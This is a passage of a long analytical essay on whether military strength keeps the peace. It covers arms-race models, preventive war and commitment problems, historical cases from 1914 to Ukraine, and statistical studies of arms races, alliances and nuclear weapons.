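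In the stable example, one state can lower both sides' arms by acting alone. If the first state gives up its grievance entirely, its arms level settles at 6.7 instead of 20, and its rival's falls to 13.3 even though the rival's own grievance has not changed. In the runaway example, giving up the grievance only slows the race. A state that wants to reassure its rival therefore has a better chance when both sides react mildly to each other's arms.

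Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Governments do sometimes stop to think, and no economy can support an army that grows forever. The equations also do not model war, so they cannot show whether arms races cause wars. Researchers have tried to settle that question with statistics. The equations also cover only two states. Seitz and Ji point out in *When competition becomes contagious* that weapons built for one rivalry can threaten a third country's nuclear arsenal and draw that country into the competition.

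### When power is shifting

War can also break out between two states that have no secrets from each other and would both prefer a deal. For example, a declining state and a rising one might have to divide 100 units now and another 100 later. Each side loses 10 units if they fight, and the winner of a war now takes all 200. The declining state has a 75% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance later.

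War now is worth 0.75 × 200 − 10 = 140 to the declining state and 0.25 × 200 − 10 = 40 to the rising one. Both would do better with a deal that gave them 145 and 55. But only 100 is available now, so at least 45 of the 145 has to come in the second period. By then the rising state could get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so it won't accept less than 70, which leaves at most 30 for the declining state. Even if the rising state hands over the whole 100 now, the most it can credibly offer is 100 + 30 = 130. The declining state expects 140 from war, so it attacks.

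*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down whenever power shifts from one period to the next by more than peace would save. In the example, the value of fighting to the rising state goes up by 30, from 40 to 70, while peace saves only the 20 that the two sides would together lose in a war.

A slower shift in power would give the declining state no reason to attack. If that state still had a 35% chance of winning a later war, the rising state could credibly leave it 145. More destructive weapons would also help prevent war. If each side lost 20 in a war, attacking now would be worth 130 to the declining state, and waiting could be worth as much as 140.

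Preventive war counts against the argument that superiority keeps the peace, because the stronger state starts the war when its superiority is about to end. Rendall and colleagues worry that a sudden jump in AI capability could shift power fast enough to create this danger, but they also see reasons to doubt that preventive war would follow. For example, policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

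Powell showed that a first-strike advantage works in the same way, because a government that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Two equal states that share a prize of 100 and would each lose 10 by fighting normally have no reason to fight. But if the state that attacks first wins 65% of the time, attacking first is worth 55 to each, and no peaceful split of 100 can give both that much.

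The same thing can happen when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as a mountain pass, because giving it up makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon had found that war can be avoided if each concession shifts power only slightly, because the side making the demands can keep each one small enough that its rival would do no better by fighting. War becomes possible when a single concession causes a jump in power. Powell calculated that this jump must be fairly large if war is destructive. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the pass would have to change the probability of victory by at least 25 percentage points to guarantee a war.

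This can happen even when both sides judge each other correctly. Powell thought that explanations of war based on what states hide from each other fit the 1930s poorly, because British leaders moved towards war as they became more certain about what Hitler wanted. Better information can prevent a war that would start from a mistake, but it can also show a government that it would rather fight its rival than meet the rival's demands.

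The expense of deterrence can become a reason for war. Powell noted that most bargaining models leave out the cost of the forces needed to deter a rival. Suppose those forces cost 3 units a year, or 60 over twenty years. A government might prefer a war with an expected cost of 40 that removes the threat for good. Someone who recommends peace through permanent strength has to explain why this expense would not lead a government to choose war.

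A rising state's promise of restraint would not solve the commitment problem because, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know the promise will be worthless once that state is dominant. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, offers a partial solution. It argues that the largest and fastest power shifts usually come from a deliberate choice, such as building nuclear weapons, and that a state may not start such a project if it knows the project would provoke an attack. In this account, the danger comes mostly from projects that are hard to see, since a state may hope to finish one in secret and its rival may attack on suspicion. The threat of preventive war can therefore keep the peace, but only where each side can see what the other is building.

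Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raised a different objection, that the theory explains why wars start but not how fighting solves the problem unless one state destroys the other. The example above avoids this difficulty by letting the winner take everything, but in most wars both states survive and still can't bind themselves to an agreement.

### Telling greed from fear

If arming can cause wars and failing to arm can invite them, a government needs to know which danger it faces. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis called the two accounts the spiral model and the deterrence model. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor who sees any concession as weakness, and war comes because the threats against him were too weak or too vague. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid, so threats confirm his fear and make war more likely.

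Misreading a rival is easy, partly because people tend to assume their own good intentions are obvious. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no country had cause to fear it unless it was planning aggression. By that reasoning, a Soviet protest was evidence that the Soviets were planning aggression, but Soviet leaders might also have protested because they feared an attack.

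Mistaking an aggressor for a frightened rival may be worse than the opposite mistake. Jervis thought that many people in Britain had learned from the First World War that arming against a frightened rival causes needless conflict, and so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders. People who understand the security dilemma may therefore be more likely to make this mistake.

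Sensible leaders can also get caught in spirals. The political scientist Charles Glaser argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation, since states that want only security can have good reasons to compete. His *Fear Factor* (2024) applies the distinction between greedy and insecure states to China and Russia. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to strengthen one's military advantages, show resolve and weaken the rival economically and politically. Dealing with an insecure state is less simple, because those measures may frighten it. Many states are probably both greedy and insecure, and threats against them need to come with assurances.

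In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd gave the most developed answer to how a government can tell which kind of rival it has. He treated a trustworthy state as one that would rather return cooperation than exploit it, as in the stag hunt, and an untrustworthy state as one that would rather exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Promises can't separate the two, because an untrustworthy state can easily make them too. A state can prove itself trustworthy with a gesture that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by copying, such as scrapping the equipment it would need for an invasion. The gesture must also be safe enough that a trustworthy state would dare to make it.

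Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A is trustworthy and would hold back. In the stag hunt table, B needs more than 50% to hold back too, so B arms. Then A scraps its invasion equipment. If a trustworthy state would do this 90% of the time and a greedy one 30% of the time, B's estimate rises to 67%, which is enough. But if being caught unarmed would be catastrophic for B, it needs 87.5%. A second equally convincing gesture would raise B's estimate to 86%, so B would need a third. The states with the most to fear are therefore the hardest to reassure, although defences that protect B without threatening A could lower the threshold.

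Trust can also substitute for a binding promise when power is shifting. In the example of the rising state, the 145/55 deal would give the declining state 100 now and 45 later. If the rising state broke its word, the declining state would get at most 30 later. The declining state does better to wait if it thinks the chance that the rising state will keep the deal is more than two-thirds. It has to trust whoever will govern the rising state by then, which is harder than judging its present leaders.

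In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Sebastian Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face the security dilemma, whatever their weapons and geography, and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. If he is right, convincing gestures of reassurance between great powers will be rare. But his claim is about competition, which does not always lead to war.

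## What the historical cases show

Arming may deter a rival or frighten it into war, and people who disagree about which is more common usually argue from a few famous episodes. Most of these episodes contain some evidence for both views. Private records of what leaders believed at the time can sometimes help to decide which view fits better.

### The naval race before 1914

In 1898 Germany began building a battle fleet to make itself a world power and to discourage Britain from opposing it. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz designed the programme around his "risk theory", a form of deterrence. The German navy had to be able to hurt the Royal Navy so badly that Britain would avoid a fight, even if Germany could not win one. By 1914 Germany had seventeen modern battleships and the second-largest navy in the world, though it was about 40% smaller than Britain's.

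British governments did not react as Tirpitz had predicted. They outbuilt Germany, brought ships home from distant stations and settled their colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907.

Those who think strength keeps the peace can fairly say that Britain won this race. It kept its lead, Germany was shifting money to its army by 1912, and the German fleet spent most of the war in port. Others argue that Tirpitz's ships helped turn Britain into an enemy, as the spiral model would predict. Both views may be right, but neither shows that the race caused the war. The crisis of July 1914 began in the Balkans, at a time when relations between Britain and Germany were improving.

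That crisis is better evidence about threats than the race is, because there are records of what German and Austrian leaders expected. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) compared how these leaders responded to threats from three countries.

| Threat from | Would it fight? (expectation beforehand) | Response to its threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serbia | Almost certainly | Austria believed it and attacked anyway |
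| Russia | Perhaps an even chance | Germany believed it and prepared to blame Russia for the war |
| Britain | Possible but less likely | Germany half believed it and briefly urged Austria to hold back |

Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, thought Germany had a reasonable chance of beating Russia and France but feared a war that also included Britain. After a clear British warning reached Berlin on 29 July, he cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, but gave up when he heard that Russia was mobilising.

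The Serbian and Russian threats were credible to the attackers, but neither prevented an attack. The evidence for Bethmann's estimates is his assistant's diary, which some historians distrust. A credible threat is therefore not enough unless the threatened harm is also bad enough to deter. British superiority at sea did not keep the peace either, because battleships could not stop an army marching on Paris.

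### Germany in the 1930s

Hitler's Germany is the usual example of what happens when nobody makes a credible threat in time. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had closed to the German army. France probably had the stronger army, but it did nothing. Hitler annexed Austria in March 1938, and that September Britain and France agreed at Munich to let him take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. Britain promised to defend Poland only after he occupied Prague the following March.

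By that time Hitler had reason to doubt such promises. According to notes of a speech in August 1939, he told his generals that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. The remark is evidence about the promises' credibility that does not depend on the attack itself. It also fits Schelling's view that a government that gives way in one place will find it harder to convince anyone elsewhere.

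It is much less certain that firmness would have kept the peace. Notes of a meeting in November 1937 record Hitler telling his military chiefs that Germany must use force by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries were rearming and its lead would shrink. A leader who thinks like this may respond to British rearmament by attacking sooner, as in the models of preventive war. Chamberlain's defenders add that in 1938 Britain had few modern fighters and an unfinished chain of radar stations. His critics reply that Germany also used the extra year to rearm and acquired the Czech army's tanks.

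Even Munich, which most people remember as the classic failure to threaten, is hard to classify. Hitler had planned to invade Czechoslovakia by 1 October 1938, but he accepted a conference after Britain mobilised its fleet. Lebow and Stein's *Deterrence* (1990) criticised earlier studies for counting too many crises as deterrence successes, yet Fearon reports that it counted Munich as one of very few successes, though a "partial or short-lived" one.

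Concessions did not satisfy Hitler, so the 1930s are strong evidence that threats are necessary against a state bent on conquest, but weaker evidence that threats would have been enough. An earlier stand might still have led to war, though a shorter one on better terms. France's experience in 1936 also shows that military superiority does not deter if the stronger side is unwilling to use it.

### The Cuban missile crisis

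For years the public knew only that Kennedy had threatened force over Cuba and promised not to invade. The settlement also involved American Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, demanded that the United States remove the Jupiters. Kennedy did not mention Turkey in his formal reply, but that evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to discuss them with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

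The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published Dobrynin's cable about the meeting alongside the American accounts. Dobrynin told Moscow that Robert Kennedy had offered to withdraw the missiles in four or five months if nobody mentioned it publicly. In his posthumous memoir, Robert Kennedy refuses any exchange. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to the deal from the text.

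The president misled people too. Within hours of the settlement, he told his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, that "we couldn't get into that deal", according to the History News Network. But Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* cites a report by Henry Kissinger that almost all of Italy's leaders believed there had been an agreement.

Believers in strength can answer that the concession was small. Khrushchev called it symbolic because the missiles were obsolete. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, drawing on Soviet archives in *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), found that he had already told his colleagues they must retreat before Dobrynin's report arrived. If so, the threat and the promise not to invade were the main reasons he retreated, and the concession on the Turkish missiles made the retreat easier to accept. Even on this account, Kennedy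 combined the threat with an assurance. Politicians who cite Cuba as a triumph of firmness alone are relying on a version of events that Kennedy's advisers had doctored.

The United States also had far more long-range nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. This advantage may have made Khrushchev more willing to retreat, but it probably helped cause the crisis too, since he put missiles in Cuba partly to offset it.

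Luck is harder to measure. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the plane without permission from Moscow, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans planning an invasion did not know about. Robert Kennedy warned Dobrynin that returning fire could start a chain reaction. According to a history published by the National Security Archive (2024), Robert McNamara, then secretary of defence, later challenged the idea that leaders can manage such a crisis.

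Sorensen wrote that Kennedy had put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Nobody can check that guess. But if the lower figure was right, a peaceful ending was still twice as likely as war, so the peaceful outcome is weak evidence that threatening force was safe.

### The end of the Cold War

US-Soviet relations were dangerous again in 1983. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and in November NATO began deploying new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in protest. Four years later Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF treaty, which abolished that class of missiles on both sides.

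Many Americans credit Reagan's toughness. Secret directives of 1982 and 1983 laid out a strategy of building strength, containing Soviet expansion, encouraging change inside the Soviet empire and negotiating. The missiles are probably the best evidence for this reading. Moscow rejected an offer to abolish them all, then accepted one after NATO deployed its own. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) makes a similar case about the talks on long-range weapons, arguing that the 1991 treaty was a victory for Washington's idea of strategic stability and tipped the nuclear balance against Moscow.

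The historian Melvyn Leffler (2018) gives more credit to reassurance, and more to Gorbachev than to Reagan. He points to Saturday breakfasts that began in November 1983, where Reagan's senior officials agreed not to seek military superiority or try to bring down the Soviet system. He thinks Reagan's evident wish to abolish nuclear weapons later helped convince Gorbachev that reform at home was safe. The account of the breakfasts comes from Jack Matlock, the official who organised them and favoured negotiation, but Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary who ran the arms build-up, also attended.

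The timing somewhat favours Leffler. American pressure was already intense in 1983 and 1984, when Moscow conceded almost nothing, and Soviet policy changed only after Gorbachev took over in March 1985. Those who credit American strength can reply that the Soviet leadership chose a reformer because it was losing the competition. That is possible, though the Soviet economy had many problems that Reagan did not cause.

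Gorbachev also made the kind of concessions that Kydd thought could build trust. Under the INF treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and Gorbachev let American inspectors into Soviet bases. The treaty is hard to explain without both NATO's missiles and a Soviet leader who wanted a different relationship.

Reagan was also more cautious than his reputation suggests. According to The New Republic, Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that Reagan would have started shooting down Russian planes after one collided with an American drone over the Black Sea. But when the Soviets shot down an airliner in 1983, Reagan condemned them harshly, did not retaliate with force, and kept his arms negotiators at work.

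### Ukraine's assurances

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. In December 1994 it confirmed that it would give the weapons up, and Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, listed by the United Nations as a *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) on nuclear non-proliferation. The three governments reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders and not use force against it. They promised to seek help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. If a government broke any of the other promises, the signatories had agreed only to consult.

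Ukraine had asked for guarantees rather than assurances, but guarantees would have amounted to an alliance, and none of the other governments was willing to give them (Euromaidan Press, 2014). The United States and Russia reaffirmed the assurances in 2009 (Polskie Radio, 2025). Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in February 2022.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer has made arguments for both readings. In 1993 he wrote that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. In 2014 he blamed the conflict mainly on the West's efforts to bring Ukraine into its camp. NATO had declared in 2008 that Ukraine would become a member but gave no date, which may have alarmed Russia without protecting Ukraine.

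Each argument has problems. Moscow controlled the launch codes for the weapons in Ukraine, so Kyiv would have needed time to make them usable, and Russia would have had a reason to attack first. If NATO's approach provoked the invasion, it is unclear why Russia did not attack Finland, which joined in 2023 and roughly doubled NATO's land border with Russia. Vladimir Putin also published an essay in 2021 arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests that he wanted more than a buffer against NATO.

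Ukraine was able to resist Russia's invasion in 2022 and drove its forces back from Kyiv, which Putin seems not to have expected. Before the invasion, US President Joe Biden had ruled out sending troops to fight, so the main Western threat was sanctions.

The strongest lesson is that assurances with no means of enforcement will not reliably protect a weak state from a strong neighbour that comes to want its land. Russia has never invaded a NATO member, which suggests that an alliance would have protected Ukraine better, although trying to join one might have started the war earlier.

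### Neighbours who stopped threatening each other

In the 1950s the political scientist Karl Deutsch developed the idea of the security community, the most peaceful level on Diehl's scale. He thought trade, travel and communication gradually created a "we feeling". Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett revived his work in *Security Communities* (1998) and put more emphasis on shared norms and identities.

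Kupchan (2010), in *How Enemies Become Friends*, accepts the realist view that rivalry is normal but argues that states can escape it. In his account, one state starts by making a concession, usually because it has too many enemies to resist them all. The process continues because the other state responds with restraint, ties between the two societies grow, and people on both sides eventually stop thinking of the other country as an enemy.

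Norway and Sweden are a good test of whether durable peace requires threats. In 1905 Norway broke away from its union with Sweden, and both countries mobilised troops. They then negotiated a neutral zone along the border, and Norway agreed to dismantle fortifications there. Kupchan dates their reconciliation from 1905 to 1935. Nordic governments also settled territorial disputes peacefully. Finland and Sweden accepted a League of Nations decision on the Åland Islands in 1921, and Denmark and Norway took their dispute over eastern Greenland to an international court, which decided it in 1933.

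Realists often reply that such peace was possible only under American protection. In a round table on Kupchan's book, Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues (2012) point out that Western Europe's security community formed after 1949 with American aid, NATO membership and American bases. The realist explanation fits Western Europe better than it fits Norway and Sweden, which reconciled before NATO existed. Sweden did not join NATO until 2024.

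The other realist reply is that force had already settled the important questions. Sweden had fought Denmark repeatedly and invaded Norway in 1814, and the mobilisation of 1905 gave both sides a reason to compromise. This is a fair account of how the peace began, but it does not explain why Sweden, with more than twice Norway's population, did not use its advantage after the forts came down. Norway still had an army, so deterrence cannot be ruled out, but fear of that army can hardly have been the main reason for Sweden's restraint. The case fits the view that threats may be needed only until relations change.

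The peace between the United States and Canada took longer to become secure. American forces invaded Canada in the War of 1812, and Britain did not withdraw its last garrisons until 1906, at the end of the period in which Kupchan thinks Britain and the United States became friends. Stacie Goddard, a reviewer in the round table, argues that Britain gave way mainly because it was in relative decline and faced threats elsewhere, and that talk of shared Anglo-Saxon identity may only have helped justify the retreat at home. American and Canadian officers still had plans for war with each other in the 1920s, and the American army kept its plan into the 1930s. By the strictest standard, durable peace began only shortly before the Second World War.

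American protection cannot explain why the United States itself left Canada alone. The imbalance of power between them cannot explain it either, because the United States was also much stronger than Mexico in the 1840s and took about half its territory.

Donald Trump tested this peace in January 2025, when he said he would use "economic force" to make Canada part of the United States. He ruled out military force against Canada, but refused to rule it out to take Greenland from Denmark. Even a very old peace depends partly on who governs. Still, for decades neither country prepared to fight the other, which would be very hard to explain if durable peace strictly required threats.

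### Which events count as deterrence

Kupchan complains that scholars neglect stable peace because nothing happens, and successful deterrence is easy to overlook for the same reason. If a government decides against an invasion because it fears the response, there may be no crisis to study and no record of the decision. Historians write about 1914, 1938 and 1962 because deterrence failed or nearly did, so a collection of famous cases will tend to make threats look less effective and more dangerous than they are. The opposite mistake is to count every quiet year as a success for deterrence, even if nobody was thinking of attacking.

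The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett tried to avoid both mistakes by counting crises in which a country had threatened an attack and a third country had responded by threatening to defend the victim. They found 58 and judged that deterrence had succeeded in 34, almost 60%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reassessed Huth and Russett's cases using the same definition. They accepted only ten as real attempts at deterrence and found at most two successes.

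Much of the difference came from the evidence each pair required. Huth and Russett looked for visible behaviour, such as troop movements and official statements. Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence that the attacker had seriously intended to attack and the defender to defend, since governments move troops for many reasons. Huth and Russett replied that without fixed rules, a researcher who knows how a crisis ended may interpret each side's intentions to fit the outcome. They also objected to the one success that Lebow and Stein considered solid, in which the United States stopped Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, because in their view Washington had threatened to cut off aid, not to fight.

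Fearon thought both pairs had overlooked which governments start crises. A government that expects resistance will start a crisis only if it is highly motivated, and such a government is hard to stop. The most credible threats should therefore fail most often in the crises that do occur, even if they prevent many others.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 governments are tempted to attack a small country. Twenty are determined, and 80 want an easy gain. If a protector's commitment is obvious, perhaps only 4 of the 80 will start a crisis, along with the determined 20. The 4 back down when the protector threatens them, and the 20 attack. A researcher studying these 24 crises will find that threats worked in 17% of them. If nobody expects the protector to act, all 100 start a crisis, and 80 back down when it unexpectedly threatens them. Threats now appear to work 80% of the time. The obvious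 commitment looks less effective, even though it prevented 76 crises.

Fearon found that Germany backed down in 1903 under an American threat but not in 1914 under a much more credible Russian one. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela and did not expect American resistance. It accepted arbitration after Theodore Roosevelt assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean, although it was doubtful that he would have gone to war. In 1914 Germany accepted a serious risk of war with Russia from the start, so the Russian threat failed.

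If Fearon is right, discarding the doubtful threats left Lebow and Stein with the crises in which threats were most likely to fail. They would then have found a low success rate even if deterrence usually works. This does not show that deterrence usually works, because both lists still omit potential attacks that never led to a crisis. *Practicing Coercion* reanalysed the evidence using formal logic and found that Lebow and Stein's cases supported the core claims of deterrence theory better than Huth and Russett's did. It also concluded that historical records alone were unlikely to settle the dispute. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* describes a later data set that covers 1895 to 1985 and adds compromise as a third possible outcome. Munich probably belongs in that category.

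## What the statistical studies find

Researchers try to correct for the bias in famous cases by also including peaceful years. Most treat a pair of states in a given year as one observation, so France and Germany in 1925 count as much as France and Germany in 1940. Much of the data comes from the Correlates of War project, which covers wars from 1816 onward and normally counts a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. Because wars are rare, many researchers also count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

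Some pairs of states, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have never fought, and no threat is needed to explain why. When researchers add years without conflict to their data, they may include thousands of such pairs, and they have to avoid treating that peace as evidence for whatever the pairs have in common.

### Evenly matched and lopsided pairs

*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) is the best-known study to compare many possible causes of war at once, and it covers all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. Bremer tested seven factors that theory or earlier evidence had linked to war, checking whether each still mattered with the others held constant. Six conditions made a pair war-prone. From most to least important, they were a shared border, no alliance between the two states, no advanced economy, no democracy, no overwhelming advantage in power on either side, and the presence of a major power.

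Lopsided pairs of states fought less, which supports the view that superiority is safer than parity. But lopsidedness was only fifth on the list, and Bremer concluded that the idealist recipe for peace might be better than the realist one. The seventh factor, how heavily armed the two states were, did not make the list.

Bremer counted wars regardless of who started them, so weak states' fear of attacking does not fully explain the result. But the result may partly reflect weak states giving in, since a government that hands over a province because it cannot fight appears in the data as peaceful.

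Power is also hard to measure. Researchers usually combine population, industrial output, troops and military spending into a single score. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel reported in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) that the ratio of two states' scores predicted who would win a dispute barely better than guessing. Two states with similar scores may therefore not have looked evenly matched to their leaders.

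In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler examined whether wars among the strongest states between 1860 and 1975 came when one state was overtaking another. They found five wars in the ten cases where one state was overtaking an equal, and none in the ten where the two sides were unequal or neither was overtaking the other. Great-power wars between 1648 and 1815 also tended to come when a challenger and its allies had caught up with the leading state. Twenty cases is a very small sample, and the two world wars account for most of the five. Still, the evidence suggests that overtaking is more dangerous than equality itself, as the models of preventive war predict.

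### Arms races

Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) started a long argument about arms races. It looked at 99 disputes between major powers and found that 23 of the 28 preceded by an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace identified arms races by multiplying the two states' rates of military growth.

Diehl (1983), also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce this result and criticised both Wallace's index and the way he had counted disputes. The index multiplied two states' growth rates, so a one-sided build-up (9 × 1) could score the same as a race (3 × 3). Wallace had also split the world wars into many separate pairs of states, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, and these pairs supplied most of his wars. With Diehl's coding, disputes after a race were still more likely to become wars, but the difference was small enough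 to be due to chance.

To test whether arms races make disputes more likely to escalate, Susan Sample combined different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), she found a positive and statistically significant link in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Steven Miller (2025) used newer data to compare confrontations between strategic rivals, following a 2005 study by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison that had also found that arms races between rivals made war more likely. Miller warns that his measure of military build-ups is unfinished.

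| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's 82% was far too high, but none of these comparisons supports the Roman maxim. Miller points out that even the critics who discredited Wallace's figures did not find that arming leads to peace.

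A correlation between arms races and war does not show that arms races cause wars, because states arm where they already expect to fight. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of rivals. The chance of war over the next decade is 30% for the 200 pairs with terrible relations and 5% for the 800 with tolerable relations. Suppose also that the hostile pairs are much more likely to start an arms race, but that the race itself has no effect on the chance of war. Pairs in arms races would still go to war more often than other pairs, because more of them were hostile to begin with.

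| | Pairs that race | Wars among them | Pairs that don't race | Wars among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile pairs | 120 | 36 | 80 | 24 |
| Other pairs | 40 | 2 | 760 | 38 |
| All pairs | 160 | 38 (24%) | 840 | 62 (7%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that racing more than triples the risk of war. In this table, hostility causes the entire difference, which is about as large as the one Sample and Miller found.

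The comparison can even get the direction of the effect wrong. If racing halved the risk of war for every pair that did it, there would be 19 wars among the 160 pairs that raced, or 12%, which is still more than the 7% among the pairs that did not. Arms races would look dangerous even though they prevented half the wars those 160 pairs would otherwise have fought.

The obvious remedy is to compare pairs that are equally hostile. In the first example, hostile pairs go to war 30% of the time whether they race or not, so the false effect disappears. This is why Gibler and his colleagues, and later Miller, studied only rivals. But some rivals hate each other more than others, and nobody has a good yearly measure of their hostility. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to work out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Sample accepted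 much of this in her reply that year, *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*. The question is still open. Ioannis Nioutsikos describes the debate as a stalemate and objects that calling two states rivals does not explain why they are arming.

Sample later also found that arms races were much less likely to end in war after 1945 than before. Nuclear weapons may be the reason. If so, races before 1945 are a poor guide to how a race between nuclear powers would end.

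### Alliances

A defensive alliance is a public threat to fight for another state, so it should test deterrence more directly than an arms race does. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds studied disputes from 1816 to 1944 and grouped alliances by what the allies had promised. She found that states were less likely to be challenged if their allies had promised to defend them, and more likely to start a dispute if their allies had promised to join an attack or to stay out of one. She and Jesse Johnson later extended the result on defence pacts into the nuclear age.

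John Vasquez had long argued that the measures realists recommend, such as arming and forming alliances, are steps towards war because each one increases mistrust and strengthens hardliners. *Do Alliances Really Deter* (2015), by Michael Kenwick, Vasquez and Matthew Powers, divided the data into ten-year periods, some with an alliance formed in the fifth year, and compared the amount of conflict before and after. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, the study found that before 1945, new defensive alliances were followed by more disputes and more wars. In the nuclear era, new alliances were followed by fewer disputes, but not by fewer wars.

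This design has the same weakness as the raw figures on arms races. A state that expects to be attacked looks for allies, so an attack soon after it forms an alliance may show only that its fears were justified. Kenwick and his colleagues tried to adjust for this and acknowledged that they had not fully succeeded.

Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their finding held under many of the changes Kenwick and his colleagues had made. One change mattered, but they argued that it suited a test of Vasquez's theory rather than a test of deterrence. The two groups were partly asking different questions. An alliance might alarm a rival when it is signed and still deter that rival for decades afterwards, as NATO may have done.

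James Morrow re-analysed both groups' data in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017). He found signs that alliances provoke conflict only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when they do. This makes sense if a state that has done nothing lately sees a new alliance against it as a threat, while a known enemy mainly learns that an attack would now bring heavier losses.

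Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, modelled the decision to form an alliance together with the later decision to attack. The model allows for hidden causes of both, such as how aggressive a state seems to its neighbours. In this model, alliances appeared neither to deter nor to provoke attacks. The method depends on finding something that makes an alliance more likely but affects the chance of conflict only through the alliance, which is hard to find in international politics.

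*Alliances and War*, Williams's chapter in a recent online textbook, also found no significant effect in data for 1816 to 2014. Williams partly attributes this to his crude measure, which counted any defence pact with any state. Johnson and Leeds had left out pacts that were secret or that did not apply to the potential attacker. A secret pact cannot deter an attack, so including such pacts would make alliances look less effective at deterrence than they are.

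The kind of alliance also matters. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) summarises a study by Leeds and others of the years 1816 to 2000. The study found that states whose alliances involved close peacetime military coordination were 23% less likely to be targeted than states whose alliances required little. If the chance of being targeted in a given year were 2%, that would reduce it to about 1.5%. Alliances may also restrain their own members. *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises* (Hwang, 2025) finds that states that had a defence pact with a major power responded less forcefully in crises, most clearly during the Cold War.

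Fearon's argument about who starts crises applies here too. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* reports that unreliable alliances deter fewer disputes than reliable ones, but the disputes they fail to deter are less likely to escalate. A state that doubts its ally will help is more willing to make concessions. Someone who looked only at disputes that occurred would therefore overrate unreliable allies.

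In a November 2025 study, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds estimated that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliance commitments triggered by war over the past two centuries. This probably understates how reliable alliances are. Attackers prefer victims whose allies look unlikely to fight, so war is more likely to test weak promises than strong ones.

### Nuclear weapons

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and Avey's (2023) review of the nuclear debate calls conventional war between nuclear-armed states exceedingly rare. The statistical question is whether these states would have fought more often without nuclear weapons.

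Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war and lesser disputes were more likely between two states when only one had nuclear weapons, but that war was far less likely when both did. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, calculated that this second result implied nuclear-armed pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. In a 2013 LSE blog post, they had traced the size of the effect to a computational error. Using methods they thought more suitable, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

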